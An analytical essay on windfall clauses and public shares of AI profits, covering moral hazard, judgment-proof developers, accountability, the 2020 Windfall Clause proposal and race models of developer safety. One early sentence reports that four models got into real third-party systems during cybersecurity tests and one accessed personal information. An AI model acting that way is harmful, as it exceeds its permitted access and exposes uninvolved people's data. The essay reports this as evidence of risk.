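# Windfall clauses for AI-generated wealth and their effect on accountability for risky deployment

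## How sharing AI profits could change the care that developers and governments take

Under a windfall clause, an AI developer commits in advance to give away a set part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed the idea to spread the gains from AI broadly across humanity, with payments that rise as a firm's profits grow relative to the world economy.

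Part of the case for windfall clauses is that humanity at large will have borne the risk of the innovations that produce the money, so it is fair for humanity to get some of it. A promised share can also affect the earlier decision about whether a system is safe enough to release. It changes what the developer stands to gain from a risky release, and it may change what a government or a voter stands to gain from allowing one. The same is true of other ways to give the public a share, such as a tax or a public stake (company shares held by a government or a public fund).

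The company that builds an AI system usually decides when to release it. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that power will rest mainly with the founders and a trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before its first public sale of shares, the seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. Trustees with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects.

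Shareholders, employees and customers gain when a release goes well, but one that goes badly can harm people with no connection to the company. In a small example that *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) cites from the filing, four of Anthropic's models got into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests, and one of them accessed an individual's personal information. At the other extreme, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

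Care means whatever a decision-maker gives up, such as time, money or market position, to reduce the chance or size of harm. It can require large sacrifices from an AI developer. Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may therefore advance faster than its safety measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

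### Moral hazard, judgment-proof firms and accountability

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. The phrase comes from nineteenth-century fire insurers, who, according to Baker's *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (1996), used it for a mix of bad character and temptation that they said they could keep out of their business. Economists kept the idea that insurance against a loss weakens the incentive to prevent it. Baker thinks economists exaggerate how strong this effect is in practice. His caution applies to any argument of this kind, because knowing that an arrangement weakens an incentive does not tell you by how much.

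A firm without insurance can also escape part of a loss if it cannot pay the full amount. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with assets of 30,000 dollars will treat an accident that brings 100,000 dollars of liability like one that brings 30,000, because either way they lose everything they have.

An injurer with assets *y* spends *x* on care. An accident would cause a loss *L*, and its probability *p*(*x*) falls as care rises. Society does best when the injurer minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. But if *y* is smaller than *L*, an injurer that must pay for any accident it causes, and weighs gains and losses at their expected value, will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Each unit of care then saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer takes too little care, or none if *y* is small enough. The same gap distorts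 the decision to take up a risky activity. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

How far this applies to AI developers depends on the size of the accident. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's money on hand at about 131 billion dollars, which would cover any ordinary lawsuit many times over. But Mills put the company's computing commitments at 750 billion, and Nolan reported that it had warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nobody could pay for the very worst outcomes. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks.

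*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information does not by itself create accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it. Ninety pages of risk warnings to investors therefore do not, on their own, make a developer accountable to the people it might harm.

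Bovens adds that the forum that passes judgement often cannot impose the consequences. An audit office, for example, may expose mismanagement but depend on parliament to put pressure on the minister. This kind of accountability fails if any body in the chain has a reason, such as money, to let the matter drop.

### An invented example: release now or delay

In this invented example, a firm can release a new AI system now or delay it for further safety work. Releasing now has a 95% chance of earning 10 billion dollars and a 5% chance of earning nothing and causing 400 billion dollars of harm, of which the firm can pay 20 billion. Delaying removes the danger and is certain to earn 8 billion. The law makes the firm pay for all the harm it causes, up to the value of its assets, and the firm cares only about its expected earnings.

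Release is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 billion to the firm, more than the 8 billion it would earn by delaying, so it releases. For society as a whole, including the firm, release is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10.5 billion. Delay would reduce the firm's expected earnings by 1.5 billion and its expected damages by only 1 billion, but it would reduce the expected harm to society by 20 billion.

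If the public takes half of the gains, the firm's response depends on who pays the damages and how much money the firm has left to pay them.

| Arrangement | Value of release to the firm (billions) | Value of delay to the firm (billions) | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 8.5 | 8 | Release |
| Public takes half the gains; firm still bears its full liability | 3.75 | 4 | Delay |
| Public takes half the gains and bears half the damages | 4.25 | 4 | Release |
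| Public takes half the gains; payouts leave the firm able to pay only 5 | 4.5 | 4 | Release |

When the firm keeps its full liability, sharing profits makes it more careful. Delay now costs the firm only 0.75 billion, because half of the forgone earnings would have gone to the public, and still saves it 1 billion in expected damages. With these numbers, the firm does better by delaying whenever the public share is above one third.

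If the public also bears half the damages, the effect disappears. Every sum the firm compares is halved, so 8.5 against 8 becomes 4.25 against 4 and the ranking stays the same. A public stake works roughly this way, because a fund that owns half of the company also owns half of the assets the company uses to pay its victims, and the private owners lose only the other half. A tax has the same effect if the firm can deduct damages from its taxable profits, and so does the expectation of a bailout. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls this expectation charity hazard and lists it, along with judgment-proofness, among the reasons firms take too little care.

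In the last row, the firm has given away so much that it can pay only 5 billion, and its expected damages fall to 0.25 billion. Dividends to ordinary shareholders would have the same effect, so a windfall payment makes the problem worse only if the firm would otherwise have kept the money. The recipients might use the money to compensate victims, but that would not make the firm more careful, because it has given the money away whether or not an accident happens.

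The margins are thin, and I chose no realism for them: they show directions, and small changes reverse the firm's choice.

If a competitor's progress cut the value of waiting from $8 billion to $7.4 billion, half of that value would be $3.7 billion, and the firm that kept its full liability would now release instead of waiting. Concern for harm to others has the opposite effect. Even without profit sharing, a firm would delay if it counted just 3 cents of every dollar of harm it could not pay for.

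Insurance could close the gap more directly. A fair premium for 400 billion dollars of cover at a 5% risk is 20 billion, and a firm that had to pay it before release would face the same expected loss as society, 10.5 billion. It would not buy the cover voluntarily, since most of the premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to the victims. A weakness of compulsory cover is that, in Shavell's model, fully insured injurers take no care if insurers cannot observe what they do, though they take efficient care if insurers can. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, favours a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer to carry them. Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes capping developers' liability to keep it insurable, on the ground that a firm's solvency already limits what it pays.

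American insurers, however, have been seeking to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, and state commissioners have approved more than 80% of their requests, according to a news report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets would at least stop payouts from emptying their reserves. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can also shut out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. In the example, a minimum of 20 billion would still leave 380 billion of harm that nobody pays for.

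### The developer's payoff, the overseer's budget and the public's willingness to object

The example shows that a public share can change the developer's own payoff, and that the direction of the change depends on terms other than the size of the share. A windfall clause takes nothing until profits are far above 10 billion dollars, so it would not change the developer's payoff from most releases. It could affect a decision only where managers see a real chance that the release will lead to enormous profits. Research into taxes and corporate risk-taking offers some evidence on whether managers respond to such distant sums.

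A share of the profits can also make the overseer less careful than the firm, because the money goes into the overseer's budget. In the arrangement where the firm keeps its full liability, the firm delays release. A treasury that counts only its revenue, however, expects 4.75 billion from release and 4 billion from delay, so it prefers release. This is revenue dependence, in which a public body relies on revenue that would fall if it restrained the activity that produces it.

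Having the treasury pay half of the firm's damages barely helps, because its expected take from release is still 4.25 billion. The treasury changes its mind only if it counts at least about 4 cents of every dollar of harm that the firm cannot pay for. If it had to cover all 380 billion of that harm, release would be worth −14.25 billion to it. The care a government takes therefore depends a good deal on who inside it collects the money, who checks safety, and whether the costs of an accident appear in either one's budget.

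Objections from the people who receive the benefits might also move a reluctant government to act. Under the same arrangement, 95 releases in 100 bring the public 5 billion dollars, where delay would have brought 4 billion, and cause no harm. People who judge by the payments will come to think that caution costs them money, but anyone who knows the odds will object, because the public's expected net result, including uncompensated harm, is also −14.25 billion dollars. The recipients and the victims may be different people if one country's citizens collect the dividend and the damage crosses borders.

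A share of AI profits could also make people more watchful by giving them something to lose, though this depends partly on the form of the share. A public fund with voting shares can question managers and vote against directors, which gives it some of the powers of a forum in Bovens's sense. A person who receives a cheque gains no such powers and has a reason to hope that the payments continue.

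## The 2020 Windfall Clause proposal and what it offers its signatories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a windfall clause in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. His "common good principle" holds that people should develop such machines only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could honour the principle by promising to share with all of humanity any profits above a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, because hardly any company expects to earn that much.

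In their full 2020 report, which followed the short 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues turned the suggestion into a contract between the developer and a distributor, an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the common good. They sketched three possible distributors: a fund run by experts, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a group of teams that would apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. OpenAI employed the lead author and helped fund the work.

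### What a signatory would owe

The windfall function sets how much a signatory owes at each level of profit. The report's illustrative function works like income-tax brackets, except that the thresholds are shares of gross world product, the world's total annual output. Its worked example is a developer that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

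| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share owed of the profit in that band | Owed on a profit of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the last $2.3 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Not reached |

The total is $488 billion, a little under 10% of the developer's profits. Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, so a company always keeps more money when it earns more. The 1% band is meant to get signatories used to paying while the sums are small, and to give a court evidence that they meant to be bound.

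The thresholds are very high. Saudi Aramco, the most profitable company of 2018, earned about $111 billion that year, or 0.13% of gross world product, and would have owed roughly $250 million under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of gross world product.

"The Windfall Clause" estimates what signing would have cost in 2019 for a developer with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost was $649 million. By comparison, the largest corporate cash donor gave away $414 million in 2015. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance, and a developer with a 10% chance would face an expected cost of $6.5 billion.

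The legal case for signing also depends on the cost being low. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, and courts in Delaware, where many large companies are registered, expect corporate donations to be reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge a grant of stock options. They accept that this argument weakens if windfall profits are imminent. They also expect companies with better prospects, whose signatures matter most, to be less willing to sign.

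### Lower political risk for the developer

In return, a signatory could expect goodwill from customers and easier hiring. One study that O'Keefe and colleagues cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. They also list lower political risk as a benefit, including the risk of "adverse regulation". They write that governments "might even feel political pressure to avoid interfering with these firms" from people who expect to gain if the firms succeed.

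The proposal's notes cite an economic model by Bruno Biais and Enrico Perotti in which a government that privatises companies gives middle-class voters enough shares to turn them away from parties whose policies would lower the shares' value. O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar trade-off for citizens who receive windfall payments from an AI monopoly, who would have to weigh the benefits of regulating it against a smaller windfall.

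This helps the company but may weaken accountability. "Adverse regulation" could mean a confiscatory tax or a rule that holds back a dangerous system until the developer has tested it properly. Both reduce profits, so someone who wants to protect a payment has the same reason to oppose both. A government whose own voters press it to leave a developer alone becomes less likely to use its legal powers, even though it keeps them all.

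The best reply is that the clause gives the developer no immunity. The developer's contract is with the distributor, and it owes the same percentage whether regulators are strict or lenient, so it cannot threaten to withhold the money. O'Keefe and colleagues say governments would remain free to tax the windfall, and say they would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause.

I think this reply rebuts the charge that the clause is a bargain with regulators. But it doesn't remove the pressure, because regulation can still reduce the profits that fund the payment. In the 2060 example, a safety rule that cost the developer $100 billion in profit would cost the beneficiaries $20 billion.

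How much pressure that creates depends on who gets the money. $488 billion shared equally among ten billion people comes to $49 each, and few voters in a rich country would probably accept a dangerous system for that. The same sum would matter more in a poor country, and far more to an organisation that depended on grants from the distributor. Most beneficiaries of a global scheme would also live outside the country that regulates the developer. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this would help protect a company's operations abroad, since other countries would probably object if a host government nationalised them. Those countries might also object to a shutdown ordered for safety reasons.

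The report comes close to this problem when it discusses moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to behave badly. A footnote adds the related worry that a clause might give its signatories "political cover" for unethical conduct. The report responds that the clause may be worth having anyway, and that its success depends partly on governments and the public continuing to press signatories to honour it. But the report has already presented relief from public and political pressure as a reason for companies to sign.

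Politicians might also take signing as a sign that the company expects to become colossal, and watch it more closely. O'Keefe and colleagues treat this scrutiny as a drawback for the company and doubt that the inference is sound. Anyone worried about accountability would see the added scrutiny as an advantage of the clause.

### How the function changes the cost of care

The report defines profits as income before income taxes, so a developer would subtract any damages it had paid, like other expenses, before calculating what it owed under the clause. Shareholders would bear 50 cents of each dollar of damages in the top band, 80 cents in the 20% band and 99 cents in the 1% band. The beneficiaries would bear the rest through smaller windfall payments. If the beneficiaries are all of humanity, the victims would help pay for their own compensation.

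Despite appearances, this does not create moral hazard, because safety work is also an expense, and in the top band a dollar spent on it costs shareholders 50 cents too. Halving both sides of the comparison leaves the company's best choice unchanged, as in the earlier example where the public bore half the damages.

The balance changes when the spending and the damages fall in different years, because the function applies to each year's profits separately. A developer that pays for safety tests before it has large profits bears their full cost. If those tests prevent an accident in a top-band year, its shareholders save only half of the damages, so the clause weakens their reason to pay for the tests. If an accident happens after profits have collapsed, shareholders bear all the damages the company can still afford, because the illustrative function doesn't refund earlier payments. Those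 payments also leave the company with less money to cover the damages.

The clause gives a developer more reason to delay a release. Waiting often means giving up a chance of enormous profits, but part of those profits would have gone to the distributor. Suppose gross world product is $100 trillion. A cautious release is certain to earn $1 trillion, and a hasty one has an even chance of earning $2.1 trillion or nothing. Without the clause, the hasty release is worth more on average, at $1.05 trillion. With it, the cautious release leaves the company $991 billion and the hasty one an average of about $936 billion. The ranking changes because the clause's rate rises with profits, so it takes a larger share of $2.1 trillion than of $1 trillion. A flat percentage would leave the ranking unchanged.

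O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that the clause would discourage innovation by arguing that windfall profits are too unlikely to have much effect on present incentives. If so, windfall profits are also too unlikely to make anyone more careful.

The report adds that less innovation might be acceptable where the public bears much of the harm, and that the clause is meant to make signatories bear some of that harm. The clause does this badly because the payment depends on profit, not harm, so a careful developer owes as much as a reckless one with the same profit.

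### Who gets paid first if the developer fails

A developer might earn a windfall, cause a disaster and go bankrupt before paying either the distributor or the victims. The 2020 report says only that the distributor would be paid before shareholders, because a company can pay dividends only out of what remains after its liabilities, and a binding windfall obligation is a liability. It does not rank the distributor against people with claims for damages. The 2019 paper by O'Keefe and colleagues says the money should go "particularly" towards reducing the downsides of the AI that produced it, but this does not entitle victims to be paid first.

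Under American bankruptcy law, the victims and the windfall distributor would ordinarily both be unsecured creditors and share what was left in proportion to their claims. If a company had $100 billion left and owed its victims $300 billion and the distributor $488 billion, the victims would get about $38 billion. Without the windfall debt, they would get the whole $100 billion.

A contract could avoid this by stating that the distributor gets paid after the victims. Paying the windfall in shares would have a similar effect, because shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss shares as an alternative to cash, though for other reasons.

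### Ways to escape the promise

A developer that owed hundreds of billions of dollars under the clause would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues address the obvious ways of doing so. If a signatory moved profits to a subsidiary, the clause could count the profits of the whole group. If it sold its AI to a company that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit, so the signatory's shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to them.

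A breach before the profits appear is harder to deal with, because the law may offer no adequate remedy. An English court assessing damages for a lost opportunity estimates how likely the opportunity was, and disregards it if the chance was only remote speculation. The distributor might have to convince a sceptical judge that the developer was on course to earn more than 1% of the world's output, while the developer held most of the evidence. The court could instead order the developer to keep its promise, but it generally won't if money is an adequate remedy, or if the order would make the developer break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith.

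Suppose a majority shareholder privately believes that one of a developer's business units has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder gets the developer to transfer the unit to a company that hasn't signed the clause, in exchange for shares in that company, and to distribute those shares to its own shareholders. The same people still benefit from the unit, but the signatory never earns the windfall. The report's answer about sales works only if the price reflects the unit's value, which hardly anyone knows in this case.

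Better drafting would help. The parties could let independent experts estimate the lost chance, though the developer would prefer experts likely to estimate it low. They could also promise the distributor a special class of shares, since courts are more willing to order delivery of something that has no substitute. Neither change would reliably recover technology from an innocent buyer.

The distributor is in a much stronger position once the profits exist, because anyone can calculate the debt. O'Keefe and colleagues also think it very unlikely that a Delaware court would block the payments at a shareholder's request, and they say a shareholder would have three years from signing to bring such a challenge.

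The clause is weak before the profits appear, and this also matters for safety. A developer that planned to escape the clause would need to hide from the distributor how capable its systems were, and it would probably hide this from regulators too. Regular disclosure to the distributor would reduce the problem, but developers may not agree to that much outside monitoring.

Even a perfectly drafted clause needs courts that can enforce it against one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues admit they can't guarantee this. Their suggestions include making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the signatory in court.

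### Lost investment and private control

Investors may prefer developers that have not signed, because those developers can promise higher returns. The more public-spirited companies would then raise less money and might lose to less scrupulous rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models this kind of competition. O'Keefe and colleagues call the concern valid and tentatively propose giving the distributor shares instead of cash and letting the developer sell new investors preferred shares with a better claim on the windfall. This protects new investors at the beneficiaries' expense, because any money paid first to preferred shareholders can't be distributed. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if bad incentives turn out to be unavoidable.

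To avoid legal complications, the distributor's shares would carry no votes. The public would gain an interest in the developer's profits but no say in what the developer released. O'Keefe and colleagues say that they address who should benefit from advanced AI and leave the question of who should control it to others. Their accountability proposals, such as outside review and duties that beneficiaries could enforce in court, apply to the people who spend the money, so a distributor could meet all of them while the developer remained as free to take risks as before.

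### Waiting until wealth is concentrated

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the money would come too late. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, they argue that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree, when the company that owes the money may be powerful enough to overturn or ignore its promise. They also argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that citizens may by then be too weak to demand their share.

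Their first piece understates how generous the clause is. It puts the payment from a company with profits of 10% of gross world product at about 1.81% of those profits, but the schedule gives 1.81% of gross world product, or about 18% of the profits. The objection about timing doesn't depend on this figure.

They also doubt that governments would let any company get so large. By their figures, the Bell telephone system's revenue peaked at 0.4% of world output, and the company was later broken up. Britain eventually nationalised the East India Company. They therefore describe two futures in which the clause pays little or nothing. In one, the developer is too strong for governments, and in the other, governments act first. The political-risk argument matters here because a promise of future payments could make the first future more likely. If the promise softened public demands to break up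 or regulate a developer, it would help the developer reach the size at which nobody could make it pay.

The reply is that any later measure would face the same problem. O'Keefe and colleagues think a new tax would be much harder to pass once a company had windfall profits to spend on fighting it, so they want signatures early. They also present the clause as a complement to taxation and other policies, and Huang and Manning accept that some redistribution may be necessary. This seems to me a good argument for signing early, but not for relying on the clause.

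Huang and Manning would rather spread skills, computing power and ownership before the wealth concentrates. They suggest, for example, that a trucking company might give shares to a public fund "in return for regulatory approval" of its driverless fleet. Early ownership of this kind can create its own accountability problem, because the public receives its shares only if the regulator approves the fleet. A windfall clause at least keeps the payment separate from the regulator's decision.

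### Whether any developer has signed

No AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause by early December 2026. The closest commitment is Anthropic's. In October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. Those shares would be worth about $50 billion at a valuation close to $1 trillion, which Anthropic reached earlier in the year.

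The plan has no profit threshold, so the fund's wealth would rise and fall with the company's value from the start. That gives its recipients a reason to care about regulation long before any windfall. Since the fund would hold shares, people with claims for damages would be paid before it in a bankruptcy. The other shareholders would still bear 95% of any damages, so the commitment should barely change how careful they want the company to be. Anthropic has ruled out spending the money on lobbying or political giving, but has not decided who will choose the beneficiaries.

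## A model of competing developers under a windfall clause

The examples so far involved a developer deciding by itself, but a developer with rivals also has to consider who will develop the technology first if it slows down. The most developed argument that a windfall clause would make AI safer is about this pressure and rests on a small mathematical model.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each have a capability *c* and choose a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where the enmity *e* ranges from 0 (a rival's success is as good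 as the team's own) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the rival could overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. The rival would prefer this, because it would have almost a 40% chance of a success worth 1 instead of a 60% chance that the leader succeeds, which is worth 0.5 to the rival. So the leader has to cut its safety until the rival no longer gains by overtaking. This happens at 0.4, where the rival would have to go down to 0.2 to win, and its expected value would be 0.2 whether or not it did. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example the chance of disaster is 60%, although the leader would have preferred to be more careful.

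The size of the lead is partly luck, so Armstrong and colleagues also average over many possible races, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and a maximum. For two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum of 2, their formulas give a 23% risk of disaster if everyone knows everyone's capability, 19% if each team knows only its own, and zero if no team knows any capability, including its own. This is a problem for outside scrutiny of developers, since scrutiny tends to reveal who is ahead. But in this model the teams choose their safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch and respond to each other over time, and found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

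### Adding the clause

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack added a pledge to this race, under which the winner gives away a share *t* of the prize. The model also includes a "donation enmity" *d*, which reflects what firms think of the recipients. When *d* is 0, a firm values a donated dollar as much as a dollar of its own profit. When *d* is 1, the donated dollar is worth nothing to the firm, and the model likewise treats everything as worthless to it after a disaster.

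If the project succeeds, the winner gets 1 − *td* and a loser gets (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *d*). Safety depends on the gap between these two amounts as a fraction of the winner's. Without a clause that fraction is *e*, and with one it is

*e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*).

The leader's safety is now its lead divided by this effective enmity. The table continues the example with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.2.

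| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader gains too. Giving away 65% of its winnings reduces the value of winning by 13%, but its project is now certain to succeed, up from a 40% chance. Without the clause, the leader could not have been this careful because the rival would have overtaken it. The rival now holds back because it receives donations if it loses, and it values those almost as highly as profit. Above 65%, the leader only loses money, since its safety cannot rise further.

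The clause improves safety only if the losers care about the recipients of the donations. If firms thought the donations were worthless (*d* = 1), enmity would stay the same however much they pledged, because winning and losing would become less attractive in the same proportion.

The share also has to be much larger than in the 2020 proposal. A 10% pledge, roughly what the developer in the 2060 example would owe, would raise safety in the race only from 0.40 to 0.44. Full safety in this model requires a 65% pledge, and the top rate in the 2020 schedule is 50%.

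### Whether firms would join

Firms might have to sign before they know who will lead. The base case in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* is the two-firm race with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. Without a clause, each firm's expected payoff is about 0.58, allowing for the chances of disaster and of losing. If both pledge the whole prize, neither has any reason to cut corners, so the race is safe and each gets 1 − *d*, where *d* is donation enmity. Both therefore do better with the clause if *d* is below about 0.4. A smaller pledge couldn't guarantee full safety, because two firms that turned out to be equally capable would still cut safety to zero as they competed.

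Firms are more willing to join a windfall clause when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the expected payoff without a clause drops to about 0.33, and firms would accept a donation enmity of up to 0.67, even though they would then be giving the whole prize to causes they like less than a rival's victory. Greater enmity between firms and technology that rewards cutting corners have similar effects. Bova, Müller and Harack advise policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get firms to sign, since the negotiations might fail.

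They also checked whether signatories would want to leave once they knew their positions. The leader in the example would still prefer the clause that makes it fully safe over having no clause, provided donation enmity was below about 0.71. If it had already pledged the whole prize, it would want to renegotiate, because it would get 0.80 instead of the 0.87 it would have got with a 65% pledge. A leader so far ahead that it would be safe without a clause would rather not have one, but its departure would not make the race more dangerous.

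A developer leaving the clause during the race is a smaller problem than one refusing to pay after it wins. The incentive to break the promise is strongest then, because the developer already has the safety benefit and only the payment is left. The model assumes that the winner pays. If the firms thought there was only an even chance of that, a 50% pledge would work like a 25% one, and safety in the example would be 0.51 instead of 0.72. Doubts about enforcement therefore make the race more dangerous well before any payment is due.

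### Changing the assumptions

In the model, the clause takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so a firm that refuses can't benefit from its rivals' donations while keeping its own profits. The 2020 clause has no such condition. If the leader alone pledged 50%, the laggard would value the leader's donations but could keep the whole prize by overtaking. Safety would still rise from 0.40 to 0.57. But signing alone might put off investors, and if that reduced the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.14, safety would fall back to 0.40. A pledge from the laggard alone would raise safety only to 0.45.

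*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs and also finds that caution by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. When one lab cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two slow down only partly. The risk of catastrophe falls 27% as much as it would if all three labs followed the same limit.

Bova, Müller and Harack also assume that a disaster leaves every firm with nothing, as would happen if it killed everyone or led to a complete ban on the technology. In many accidents, though, the firm at fault would suffer most. Suppose a losing firm could stay in business after the winner's disaster and expect 0.3. Staying behind would then give it some insurance, and the leader could choose a safety of about 0.63 without any clause. This would not remove the pressure to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an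 Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind made unsafe choices even though only winners bore the risk.

The model also doesn't make anyone pay for harm. If the winner had to pay a penalty worth a third of the prize when its project ended in disaster, safety would rise to 0.72 without a clause, the same as with a 50% pledge. This seems a more natural way to encourage care, since a developer that succeeded would keep all its profits and one that caused a disaster would pay for it. But a judgment-proof developer couldn't pay the penalty. A clause avoids that problem because the developer pays out of its profits if it succeeds.

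The model's omission of a regulator is more serious. The clause makes rival developers more content to let the leader win, which is useful because they might otherwise overtake it. But the promise of donations could also make governments reluctant to interfere, which the 2020 report lists among the benefits of signing. The model therefore doesn't account for the harm of placating anyone other than rivals, though it includes the benefit of placating them.

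### When the winner controls the donations

So far the winner and the losers have valued the donations equally, but they probably wouldn't if the winner chose the recipients. Suppose the winner values the donations as much as profit (*d* = 0), while the losers dislike them as much as a rival's victory (*d* = *e*). After a success, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − *e*, as they would without a clause. Effective enmity returns to 0.5 and safety to 0.4, whatever share the firms have pledged.

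The clause could even do harm, because some losers might rather see a rival's shareholders get rich than see its money go to political causes they oppose. If their donation enmity were 0.7, a 50% pledge would raise effective enmity to 0.6 and reduce safety to 0.33.

Larks (2023) made this objection in the online forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*. A founder who owns 10% of a company has a claim to 10% of its profits. Under a 50% clause, that claim falls to 5%, but a founder who directs the donations also controls the other half of the profits. The founder gains if directing a dollar of donations is worth more than 10 cents of personal income. Larks thinks that for very rich people with political interests, controlling such a fund is roughly as good as owning the money.

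Winning would then be worth more to the people who run the companies, even though it was worth less to their shareholders. If winning became worth 50% more to each chief executive and the value of losing stayed the same, enmity in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 and safety would fall to 0.3. Losing might also become less attractive. Executives tend to own shares in many companies, so they receive a little of a rival's profits. The clause would reduce that amount by diverting some of the profits from shareholders.

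In the replies, Ben West pointed out that the 2020 report would send the money to a trust outside the developer's control. Larks answered that the post was about how attempts to carry out the proposal looked in practice. Larks knew of no company that had set up a binding trust, and expected management to have a lot of discretion over any future trust. Misha Yagudin asked whether board oversight would help. Larks thought it would stop only the grossest abuses, since many technology companies have weak boards. West also suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would improve chief executives' incentives, but said it would make the clause much less distinctive.

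West's reply answers the objection for the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. But as the objection implies, the model's whole safety benefit depends on one condition, that rivals value the donations about as much as the winner does. An independent trust isn't enough if its trustees share the winner's politics. Larks's own remedy is for all firms to name the same beneficiaries in advance, so that the donated part of the prize goes to the same place whoever wins. Anthropic's planned fund doesn't yet meet the condition because its beneficiaries are still undecided.

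### Sharing the prize with rivals

Larks's list of beneficiaries includes the investors in every firm in the race. Larks thought paying them might reduce the incentive to race but would probably break antitrust law. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a similar arrangement and calls it a windfall clause, although the money goes to the rival rather than the public.

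In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan describes as AI that can do every human cognitive task. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the rival gets a share *S*. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*. The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player leads or follows, so the size of *D* does not affect the decision to go first. A player deploys as soon as *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

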